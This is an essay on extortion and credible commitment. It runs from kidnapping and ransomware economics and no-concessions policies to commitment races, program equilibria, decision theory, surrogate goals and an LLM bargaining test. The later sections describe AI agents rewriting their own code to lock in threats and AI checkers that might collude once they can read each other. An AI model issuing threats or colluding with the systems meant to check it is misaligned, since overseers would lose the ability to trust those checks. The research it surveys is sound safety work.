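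Selten assumed that the police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether or not he kills the hostage. Iqbal and colleagues let the two chances differ. The kidnapper still releases the hostage if killing makes capture more likely, but killing may become his best choice if releasing the hostage makes capture more likely, as it might when the hostage has seen the kidnapper's face.

The game also treats payment and release as a single exchange, so the kidnapper never has both the money and the hostage. Suppose instead that he already has a ransom of 100,000 dollars, which he would lose if caught. Prison would be as bad for him as losing another 200,000 dollars after a release or 300,000 after a murder, and killing troubles him as much as losing 10,000 if he gets away. If the police would catch him 10% of the time either way, releasing the hostage is worth 70,000 dollars to him and killing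 the hostage is worth 51,000. If the hostage's testimony raised his chance of capture to 30%, release would be worth only 10,000, less than killing.

In *Kidnap*, the political economist Anja Shortland (2019) asks why kidnappers release hostages, who are possible witnesses, after they have the ransom. Part of her answer is that local gossip and social sanctions often restrain kidnappers who take people from their own area. Foreign hostages are harder to protect this way because their families will never deal with the same gang again, though their insurers might. About twenty underwriters at Lloyd's of London dominate the world market for kidnap insurance. They share information and follow common procedures, so a gang that kills a hostage after payment can expect trouble in later negotiations. Experienced consultants also plan the handover to avoid an ambush or a second kidnapping.

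Shortland reports that 97.5% of kidnap victims return home alive. Even if every death had followed a payment, *s* would be 0.025, and the *p* at which somebody with Bob's losses should pay would rise only from 0.1 to 0.125. But the figure doesn't show how many hostages would have come home without the insurers, or how many families received a second demand.

The insurers also have to keep ransoms low. According to Shortland's paper *Governing Kidnap for Ransom*, unusually high profits for kidnappers set off waves of kidnapping and undermine the insurance market. Each insurer would like to settle its own case quickly, even at a price that endangers other insurers' clients, so insurers need rules that limit what each of them pays. Governments that negotiate with terrorists have no such rules and no obvious limit on their budgets. In *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, Shortland writes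 that their multimillion-dollar ransoms reliably trigger new kidnappings, so paying to free one hostage can leave the payer facing another demand.

### Stolen data

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for a key. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. A victim who pays such a gang relies on its promises to provide a working key and delete its copies.

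A ransomware victim can test the decryption key by opening a file, and a family can see that a hostage has come home. But nobody can check that a gang has deleted every copy of a stolen file. Keeping a copy costs almost nothing, and the gang may be able to sell it or use it for another demand. If it can, it is like the threatener in Shavell and Spier who gains by acting, and a single payment gives it no reason to hold back. A gang that wants future victims to pay has a reason to look honest, but it loses its reputation only if somebody finds out that it cheated.

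In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners seized the systems of LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware gangs. The agency found that the systems still held data from victims who had paid. Those victims had paid for deletions that never happened, though this doesn't prove that LockBit meant to use the data again.

In the same month, hackers attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims in the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom to the gang, ALPHV, which then closed down. A hacker who said he had carried out the attack for ALPHV complained that the gang had kept his share of the ransom, and said he still had the data. In April a second group, RansomHub, claimed to have the data and demanded another payment. Since ALPHV was closing down, it no longer had any use for a reputation for honesty. Even if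 it had meant to keep its promise to delete the data, it could not have deleted a copy that someone else held.

In December 2024, hackers stole data on students and teachers from PowerSchool, which sells software for keeping school records. The company paid them and received assurances that they had deleted the data. In May 2025 it said that someone was using the same data to extort money from individual school districts. PowerSchool's payment hadn't protected these customers, who had taken no part in the first negotiation.

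Insurers have done less to impose order in ransomware than in kidnapping. In King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), Shortland says that insurers paid the first, small ransoms without question because they wanted their clients back in business. Ransoms then kept growing, and hackers inside a company's systems could read its accounts to see what it could afford. She says that insurers now pressure gangs to make sure victims can recover their data. This makes the promise to restore data more reliable, since victims will stop paying a gang whose decryption keys don't work, but it doesn't help a victim find out whether a copy of the data still exists.

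Many victims seem to have little trust in the second promise. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, reported that 23% of the victims in its cases paid in the third quarter of 2025. Among those whose attackers had only stolen data, without locking any files, 19% paid. Victims who hire a negotiator may differ from those who don't. The lower rate for stolen data may mean that victims doubt payment will keep the data private, which raises *s*, or that they find publication less damaging than a business that can't operate, which lowers *h*.

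## Targets that commit to refuse

A ransomware victim who doubts a gang's promises may refuse to pay. Some targets announce in advance that they will never pay, as the American and British governments do about hostages taken by terrorists. If Alice believes such an announcement from Bob, she has no reason to threaten him. But Bob's announcement, like a threat, is about what he will do later, so Alice has to judge whether he would really refuse.

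### Whether Bob would keep his word

Suppose Alice can set her timer before she makes her demand, so that she is bound to press the button if Bob refuses. Bob can also bind himself to refuse. The table shows what each gains or loses, with Alice's result first.

| | Bob can still pay | Bob is bound to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sets no timer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice sets the timer | +1,000, −1,000 | −500, −10,000 |

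If Bob is bound to refuse, Alice does best to set no timer, and Bob then loses nothing by his policy. This is an equilibrium without threats. Bob doesn't have to convince Alice completely that he is bound. She needs at least a one-in-three chance of payment, so she leaves him alone if she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to be bound.

Suppose the timer is already running and Bob can still choose. If he refuses, he loses 10,000 dollars to save 1,000, so he pays. His policy fails the same test as Alice's threat, because keeping his word would leave him 9,000 dollars worse off than breaking it. For Alice, the difference was 500 dollars.

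Bob could arrange a penalty, *f*, that he suffers if he pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a public announcement, since a target that has promised never to give in loses credibility by doing so. Paying then costs him *d* + *f*, while refusing costs *p* × *h* on average. He therefore refuses if

*f* > *p* × *h* − *d*.

If Bob thinks there is a 15% chance that Alice will press, any penalty above 500 dollars is enough to keep him from paying. At 50% the penalty must exceed 4,000 dollars, and if he is certain that she will press, it must exceed 9,000. Some public embarrassment might keep Bob from paying someone who is probably bluffing, but probably not from paying someone whose timer he can see.

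Reputation could also support the policy. If Alice is certain to press, refusing is worthwhile only if it spares Bob more than nine later demands of 1,000 dollars. It may do so for a government that faces hundreds of potential kidnappers, but not for a man with one enemy. A target can also make itself less useful to threaten, for example by building up knowledge instead of money.

Any device Bob uses works only if Alice learns of it before she sets the timer. Suppose she will certainly threaten him if she thinks he can pay, and let *m* be the chance that she has already set the timer or never hears about his commitment. Binding himself costs him *m* × 10,000 dollars on average, and staying free to pay costs him 1,000 dollars. He should therefore bind himself only if *m* is below 0.1, which is again his critical risk.

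### When both sides commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash.

Bargaining can have the same structure. Suppose Alice and Bob can share 100 dollars if they agree on a split. Without commitments, they would take 50 each. Either can commit to accepting no less than 80, and the other then does best to accept 20.

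| | Bob stays flexible | Bob commits to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays flexible | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Alice commits to 80 | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two equilibria without randomizing, one person commits and the other gives way. Both people want to be the one who commits. In the randomized equilibrium, each commits 60% of the time, so 36% of the time they both commit and get nothing. Each averages 32 dollars, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

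In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the economist Vincent Crawford used uncertain commitments to explain why rational bargainers fail to agree. In his model, both sides take positions at the same time. Each then learns privately how much it would lose by backing down, and decides whether to do so. The two sides can deadlock even if neither has made a mistake.

A simpler version of the 100-dollar game shows why. Suppose that an attempt to commit to 80 works with probability *c*, and otherwise leaves the person flexible. If Alice tries to commit, Bob averages 50 × (1 − *c*²) dollars by trying too and 50 − 30*c* by not trying, so trying is better for him if *c* is below 0.6. If Alice doesn't try, he always does better by trying. So with *c* at 0.5 they both try, and a quarter of the time both commitments work and they get nothing. Each averages 37.50 dollars, but Bob would average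 only 35 if only he stopped trying. When *c* is above 0.6, the game becomes Chicken again.

They could do better with more moderate commitments. If each commits to refusing less than 50 dollars but accepting an even split, they agree. But this depends on a shared idea of fairness. If Alice sincerely believes she deserves 55 and Bob will accept nothing below 50, they lose all 100. Bob could instead commit to accepting a demand for 55 nine times out of ten. Alice would then average 49.50 dollars by demanding 55, slightly less than the 50 she would get from an even split, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating her share, and an honest disagreement would still usually end in a deal.

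### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that see the advantage of committing first may commit before they have thought enough. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat unless it worries enough about its reputation. So an agent that commits early can control much of what a later one does.

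Whether an agent commits "early" depends on what it has learned, and only loosely on clock time. An agent is late if it learns of another's commitment before making its own. Agents therefore have a reason to stop thinking and commit, even though more thought would help them choose a better commitment.

*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying severely. They use slightly different standards of fair bargaining, so a request that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war. Their disagreement resembles the one over 50 and 55 dollars, but the outcome is much worse than losing the 100 dollars.

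One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh the benefits of thinking longer against those of committing early, and that the benefits of committing early could still lead them to commit too soon. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an artificial agent might be able to bind itself by changing its own code, and that some such agents might be hard to retaliate against or care little about reputation. People also fight and threaten each other more when no authority restrains them. A third objection is that an agent that falls for "commit now, before it is too late" might fall for so many similar arguments that it would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't rely on it, and he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

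The argument seems stronger for threateners than for targets. If Alice commits without knowing what Bob has done, she needs a one-in-three chance that he can still pay. If Bob commits without knowing what she has done, he needs to be more than 90% sure that she hasn't set her timer and will hear about his commitment in time. Someone who would lose far more from a clash than from giving in has good reason to find out what the other side has done before committing. When both agents expect to gain a lot by committing, as in the 100-dollar game, the argument applies to them more equally.

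In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could escape the commitment race problem. It originally argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other agent until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

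### Governments that say they never pay

*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) describes how the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum in March 1973. Its demands included the release of the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. Richard Nixon, answering a reporter at a press conference, said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and murdered two Americans and a Belgian hours later. Nixon's answer then became the general American policy on hostages.

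American officials originally refused kidnappers' demands mainly to stop host governments from leaving kidnappings to them, not to deter kidnappers. When guerrillas seized the American ambassador to Brazil in 1969, Washington expected the Brazilian government to do whatever was needed to free him, and Brazil released 15 prisoners. Later, American officials also wanted to keep ransom money from terrorists, which would be a reason to refuse even if refusing deterred nobody.

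The government hasn't always kept to the policy. In the 1980s, Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. Other governments also made concessions to free Americans, and the US government did not stop families and companies from paying. In 2015, Barack Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families for paying ransoms. The table, from data Jenkins reports, shows how often kidnappers obtained a concession from anyone.

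| Hostages' country | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries whose governments reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans obtained concessions more often than kidnappers of people from the ten countries that reportedly pay. Since then, they have obtained concessions about half as often. A well-informed kidnapper would therefore have had little reason to believe the American announcement of a refusal policy before 2001, and more reason to believe it later.

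Many kidnappers may not have been well informed about the policy. Jenkins counts 356 Americans in a database of terrorist kidnappings from 1970 to 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals carried out 18 of these kidnappings and probably did not understand it. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118, and most of them seem to have been criminals who wanted cash and didn't care whether it came from a government or a family. Some terrorists also suspected that rescues and escapes were secret deals.

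Other kidnappers didn't need a concession to benefit. After kidnappers seized the American journalist Daniel Pearl in Karachi in 2002, their demands included better conditions for detainees at Guantánamo Bay. According to Chatham House's *We do not negotiate with terrorists* (2022), Khalid Sheikh Mohammed of al-Qaeda had Pearl murdered for propaganda when no ransom came. If a kidnapper gains from killing a hostage, a target's refusal to concede can't make the threat unprofitable, just as Bob's refusal can't if Alice earns money by pressing the button.

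Despite these complications, *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) found that concessions had a large effect on kidnapping. The study compared three groups of countries that made concessions with different frequency, using a statistical model that lets the usual rate of kidnapping change at dates estimated from the data. Kidnappers' success in obtaining concessions encouraged an estimated 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

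Other researchers found no sign that refusal protects a country's citizens. In a 2015 study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found little evidence that jihadist kidnappers choose victims by nationality. Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman (2017) examined the cases of 1,185 Western hostages for the think tank New America and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages.

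Both findings could be true. Brandt and colleagues estimated how kidnapping rates responded to concessions over time, whereas the other two studies compared nationalities. If kidnappers in a war zone take any foreigner they can find, a ransom for a French hostage may encourage them to kidnap more people of every nationality. Comparing French and American victims would then show no difference, even though the ransom had done harm. An American refusal would also protect French travellers as much as Americans.

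Raw totals also depend on where people travel. The database that Jenkins uses contains 149 British, 143 French and 108 German victims, but these counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many people from each country were within reach of kidnappers. Jenkins notes that after 2001 many kidnappings took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. The estimate by Brandt and colleagues could also partly reflect the rise of groups that were good at both kidnapping and bargaining. Separating these explanations would require more detailed data.

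Refusal does seem to endanger people already held hostage. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. In the New America study, about eight in ten European Union hostages held by jihadists went free, compared with one in four Americans. Some of this gap probably comes from the groups' hostility to the United States.

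Suppose that the policy accounts for the whole gap in death rates and that paying would lead to 87% more kidnappings. For every 100 Americans kidnapped under refusal, 187 would be kidnapped under a policy of paying, but deaths would fall from 47 to about 22. This calculation leaves out people killed with weapons bought with the ransoms, and hostility surely explains part of the difference in death rates. Still, it shows that refusing to pay can reduce kidnappings and yet increase hostage deaths.

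Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss, and these concessions seem to have invited further kidnappings. Uruguay refused concessions, but kidnappings continued there too, often for publicity. Argentina's government also refused, and guerrillas targeted companies instead, with ransoms rising from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Kidnapping declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, mainly because the authorities suppressed the groups responsible, often brutally.

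### Freezing the family's money

A government can try to make refusal credible by preventing a kidnap victim's family from paying. Italian magistrates could freeze the family's assets even before a law of March 1991 made this mandatory. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* reports that the law also made it a crime to try to negotiate with the kidnappers.

The official figures look impressive. Kidnappers in Italy took 631 people between 1969 and 1991, but only 38 in the years from then until the newspaper's report later that decade. However, much of the decline came before the law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta*, count an average of 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994. They treat the law as only one part of an explanation that also includes the drug trade, police action and politicians' growing fear of losing votes over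 kidnappings. (The 'Ndrangheta is the mafia of Calabria, in southern Italy.)

The kidnapping of Cesare Casella in January 1988 shows why a government might want to stop payments. His family paid a billion lire, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded more. A magistrate froze the relatives' bank accounts before the law required it, and later planned an armed ambush at a ransom handover. Police captured one kidnapper, and Casella freed himself in January 1990. The magistrate combined the freeze with force, so Casella's escape doesn't show what a freeze achieves alone.

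Families could get around the law by borrowing from friends or not reporting the crime. The businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini spent 237 days in captivity, and his kidnappers cut off part of each of his ears. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reports that they demanded 10 billion lire and received 5 billion despite the law. They either didn't know that the law blocked payment or, more plausibly, expected the family to find a way to pay.

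Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, examined 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. After 1991 there were fewer kidnappings, and most were either very short or very long. These lengths fit the kidnappers' incentives to either collect quickly, before a magistrate freezes the money, or wait while the family secretly raises it elsewhere.

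The statistical support is weak, since only about 17 of the cases came after the law. In the basic model, the law had no significant effect on how long victims were held. When Detotto and colleagues allowed for a general trend towards longer kidnappings, the law appeared to shorten them. They also report a significant increase in kidnappings that lasted four days or less, but the estimated effect is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is effectively zero. In *Ransom Kidnapping*, Detotto (2015) concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but warns that it could also affect how long victims are held and how many die.

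### Bans on ransomware payments

Governments have begun to try similar laws against ransomware. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 prohibited state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as hospitals and energy suppliers. Private companies not covered by the ban would have to tell the authorities before paying.

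These laws were public, but attackers didn't necessarily know about them or believe that victims would obey. In May 2025, people using the stolen PowerSchool data sent demands to school districts, including some in North Carolina, where state law forbade districts to pay. The extortionists may not have checked the law, or may have hoped that somebody would pay secretly. One episode can't show whether the ban reduced the number of attacks.

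A ban is less likely to deter threats here than in the button game, because carrying out the threat costs the gang very little. If publishing a victim's files costs it one dollar and it demands 1,000, it needs only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid, compared with one in three for Alice. Sending the same demand to another hundred victims is also cheap, so a gang has little reason to find out which of them are banned from paying.

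A ban that covers only public bodies may also push gangs towards private companies, as the Argentine government's refusal pushed guerrillas towards business executives. A hospital that can't treat patients may lose more by refusing than by paying both the ransom and a fine. To deter payment, the penalty has to exceed *p* × *h* − *d*, which is largest for the victims that most need their systems back.

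## Agents that can read or predict each other

A ban on ransom payments doesn't deter a gang that doesn't know about it or expects victims to break it. Suppose instead that Alice can see exactly what Bob would do if she threatened him, and he can see exactly what she would do if he refused. Neither could bluff, but that doesn't determine whether she threatens him or whether he pays.

### Programs that read each other

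Game theorists study such agents with *program games*. Each player hands in a computer program, which receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player could do better by handing in a different one.

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gives both players 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect. Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who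 switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects.

This conditional promise to cooperate needs no bond or reputation, because the players have no later chance to change their minds. But it fails if one program's text contains an extra space. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, devised by Andrew Critch and colleagues, that tolerates such differences. It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though it seems circular for each to cooperate only if it can prove that the other will.

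A program can also run the other program to see what it does. If both programs did this, they would run each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that avoid this by cooperating in a small fraction of cases without running the other program. If that fraction is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. With three players, each simulation can start nearly two more on average, so the chain may never end.

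Extortion can also succeed in a program equilibrium. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) states the general result that program equilibria can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. Bob can guarantee himself very little, because Alice can press the button whatever he does. In one equilibrium, Alice's program presses unless Bob's pays 1,000 dollars, and Bob's pays that sum if Alice's would otherwise press but refuses any larger demand. The same construction works for 9,900 dollars. In another equilibrium, Bob's program always refuses and Alice's never presses.

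When Alice hands in a program, she has no final decision left to make, so she can no longer back down. But there is also more than one possible equilibrium again, where Selten's test had left only one.

### Who adapts to whom

*Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches the same impasse with two agents, Alice and Bob, who can see each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. Alice may foresee that Bob will refuse, and so make no threat. Or Bob may see that Alice has verifiably committed to pressing her threat, and so pay. Baumann finds both outcomes plausible and sees no obvious solution. He also doubts that we can say whether better prediction on both sides would help threateners or targets.

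Each side predicts the other correctly in both outcomes. The outcomes differ in which side has a fixed plan and which adapts to it, and perfect prediction doesn't determine that.

Baumann reports an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the side that can't predict has the advantage. Suppose Alice, an AI system, can read Bob's mind but he can't read hers. If Bob resolves never to pay, Alice sees this and leaves him alone. If Alice commits to pressing her demand, Bob can't see that commitment, so it doesn't influence him. Bob therefore gets the advantage of committing first.

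I think this argument shows that being readable helps someone who can commit, not that ignorance helps. If Bob would give in under pressure, Alice can see that too, and she can collect as long as he thinks the chance of her pressing is above 0.1. She can also commit before she reads him, which is how commitment races start.

### What different decision theories recommend

A *decision theory* is an account of how to choose, given what you want and believe. Under *causal decision theory*, you compare the effects of your possible acts and treat everything that has already happened as fixed. If Alice follows this theory and has no timer, she doesn't press after a refusal, because pressing would cost her 500 dollars and gain her nothing.

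Baumann compares this to the thought experiment *Parfit's hitchhiker*, in which a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and can predict what he will do later. The driver will rescue him only if he will pay once they reach town. In town the man would be safe and have no reason to pay, so the driver leaves him behind. Baumann suggests that targets could similarly ignore threats from purely causal agents. This holds only if such agents lack outside help, such as a timer. A causal Alice can set a timer beforehand because setting it causes Bob to pay. A causal Bob who sees it running does pay, since he can no longer affect whether she sets it.

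Under *evidential decision theory*, you choose the act that you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. Baumann lists this among the theories that may favour refusal, because people who refuse are less likely to receive threats. But once Bob has received a threat, refusing can't be evidence that he won't receive it. So Bob also pays if he follows this theory, unless he is thinking about later threats.

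In *updateless decision theory*, you follow the policy that would have looked best before you learned what situation you were in. In *functional decision theory*, a close relative, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it matters, including in the mind of someone predicting you. Under either theory, Bob may refuse even with the timer running, because being a person who refuses makes Alice less likely to set the timer.

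Whether this is a good policy depends on how well she predicts him. Suppose she is right with probability *a*, whichever policy he has, and sets the timer only if she predicts that he will pay. A policy of paying costs Bob *a* × *d* on average. A policy of refusing costs him (1 − *a*) × *h*, because he suffers the harm whenever she mistakes him for someone who pays. Refusing is the better policy when

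*a* > *h* / (*h* + *d*),

which is 10/11, or about 91%. If Alice is right 95% of the time, paying costs him 950 dollars on average and refusing costs 500. If she is right 80% of the time, paying costs 800 and refusing costs 2,000.

### The argument for refusing

The case for refusing on principle has four premises.

1. Alice threatens Bob only if she expects him to pay.
2. What she expects depends on what he would really do.
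3. Bob can be someone who would refuse even with the timer running.
4. Bob does better if he is never threatened than if he pays.

If all four are true, Bob should be someone who refuses. The fourth is hard to dispute, but each of the others can fail.

The first is false for a kidnapper who gains from killing a hostage, for a ransomware gang that loses almost nothing by threatening everyone, and for Alice if she set her timer before she learned anything about Bob.

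The second premise requires Bob to believe that if he were a refuser, Alice would have noticed and left him alone. It is not enough for her to predict his actual choice correctly. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* distinguishes programs that can read each other as they are from players who would also have predicted each other correctly if they had chosen differently, and Bob needs something like the latter.

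Causal decision theorists object to acting on the third premise. Once the timer is running, refusing costs Bob 9,000 dollars more than paying and can't change what Alice has already done. A defender of refusal can reply that anyone who reasons this way is the sort of person Alice threatens. Paying does have better effects at that point, though a policy of refusing is better to have if Alice is a good predictor. The two sides disagree about whether the effects of the act or the better policy should guide Bob once the timer is running.

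Another objection is that Alice can make the same argument for herself. Bob pays only if he expects her to press, and what he expects depends on what she would really do. So her policy should be to press after any refusal, and to threaten people even if she expects them to refuse. That makes Bob's first premise false. If both adopt their policies, she loses 500 dollars and he loses everything. Each argument assumes that the other side will adapt but gives it no reason to.

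Baumann suggests that an updateless Alice might hold back because, before she knew which side she would be on, she was as likely to be the target as the threatener. If agents like her all decide alike, the payments cancel out on average, but every failed threat destroys 10,500 dollars. If 5% of threats fail, a policy of extortion costs each agent an average of about 262 dollars per threat it is involved in. But this gives Alice no reason to hold back if she thinks the people who might threaten her decide independently of her.

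He adds that an updateless target might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. Bob could then refuse even if he were certain that Alice would carry out her threat. The threat would be fully credible by almost any definition, but Alice would gain nothing from it.

### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

Since neither side can be sure of winning such a contest, Baumann proposed in 2017 that targets should make failed threats less harmful. A target would do this by adopting a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that leads threateners to threaten something the target doesn't really care about.

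Suppose Alice has a second button. Pressing it costs her 499 dollars and burns a box of play money that is worthless to Bob. Bob hands his decisions to a representative, perhaps an AI system, that treats losing the play money like losing his 10,000 dollars. The table shows Alice's and Bob's actual gains and losses, with Alice's listed first.

| | Representative pays | Representative refuses |
|---|---|---|
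| Alice makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice threatens Bob's real money | +1,000, −1,000 | −500, −10,000 |
| Alice threatens the play money | +1,000, −1,000 | −499, 0 |

If the representative is equally likely to pay in both cases, Alice does slightly better by threatening the play money. Bob still loses 1,000 dollars whenever the representative pays, but he loses nothing when it refuses. Unlike a vow never to pay, this arrangement doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely she is to threaten him.

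Credibility is again the weak point. Bob would secretly like his representative to refuse when only play money is at stake, and Alice knows this. Suppose she thinks the representative would pay 60% of the time to protect his real money, so that threatening it gains her $400 on average. Threatening the play money gains her $400.40 on average if the chance of payment is the same, but only about $399 if it is 59.9%. A very small doubt is therefore enough to make her go back to the first button and threaten the real money.

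Bob could make the play money cheaper to burn. If burning it cost Alice 400 dollars, she would threaten to burn it as long as she thought the chance of payment was above about 57%. But the threat would then be worth making at only a 29% chance of payment, compared with 33% before, so Bob might receive more threats.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda notes that this could get worse if Bob adopts a second surrogate goal to protect the first, since each has to be slightly easier to threaten than the last. The agenda also suggests a partial solution to the problem of getting Alice to believe Bob. He might use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a claim without revealing anything else, to show her that his representative has the surrogate goal without showing her how it will respond to a threat.

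### Improvements that are safe to accept

Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A change to a game is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true however the players would have played the original game. In their opening example, two countries want to annex the same oil-rich desert, and each fears a war if both insist.

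The countries could agree on a division, but they may disagree about what would happen without an agreement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves. Each also has a reason to claim to expect this, even if they don't.

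Their solution keeps the game but changes what its outcomes lead to. The table shows one of their examples, with the first driver's payoff first.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The drivers each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, having committed beforehand to what will happen for each combination of answers. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average payoff of −2. The other improvements come from an extra move available to the second driver, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this move alone, but under the agreement he makes it and the first driver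 shares the gain with him.

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers' incentives stay the same. In both versions, a driver does better to dare if the chance that the other will dare is below one in six. If the agreement made crashes harmless, both drivers would dare more often, and neither could be sure of gaining from the agreement. The argument assumes that players play two games with the same structure in the same way. That may be truer of programs than of people, who might find a loss of 2 much less frightening than a loss of 9.

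Agreements like this need a way to make players keep them. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check by looking at what the players did, such as a promise not to use a certain action.

Programs that read each other can also avoid some clashes without a joint agreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that have to agree on a meeting time. The first assistant's owner gets 3 from the first slot and 1 from the second, while the other owner gets 1 from the first and 3 from the second. A third slot gives each owner 1. If the assistants choose different slots, neither owner gets anything, and this may happen because each assistant insists on its owner's favourite.

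DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a step in which the programs *renegotiate*. Each program first computes what would happen if both insisted. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement on it, such as the third slot, they choose that improvement. Otherwise they act as they would have without this step. Players have a reason to add the step as long as they believe nobody will punish them for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, under similar assumptions, players can secure at least the worst payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 each in the meeting example. But the result relies on programs that can read each other's code exactly.

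### Whether the machine does what its program says

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing physical buttons. Each can read the other's program, but reading it doesn't prove that its output controls the robot's hand. Alice could show Bob a program that presses the button after a refusal, and then unplug the machine. Program games assume that a player's program determines what the player does, so they don't address this part of the credibility problem.

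If an AI system binds itself by rewriting its own code, the target also has to know that the system can't rewrite the code again later. According to the agenda, AI systems also lack the signals of intent that evolution gave people, such as visible anger. A system that is becoming harder for others to understand might therefore have reason to commit itself while they can still check what it will do.

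Most agents will know much less about each other than programs do in these games. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a deployed model that others can question but can't look inside. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving programs more information about each other increased cooperation. They see this as a possible danger because AI systems meant to check each other's work might collude.

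The effect of more information on extortion is less clear. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but could also let agents verify cooperative ones.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tests whether language models can act on a surrogate goal. Each of its 101 scenarios has an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn some of its own money. The aim was to make a model give in to the surrogate threat exactly as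 often as it had given in to the ordinary one.

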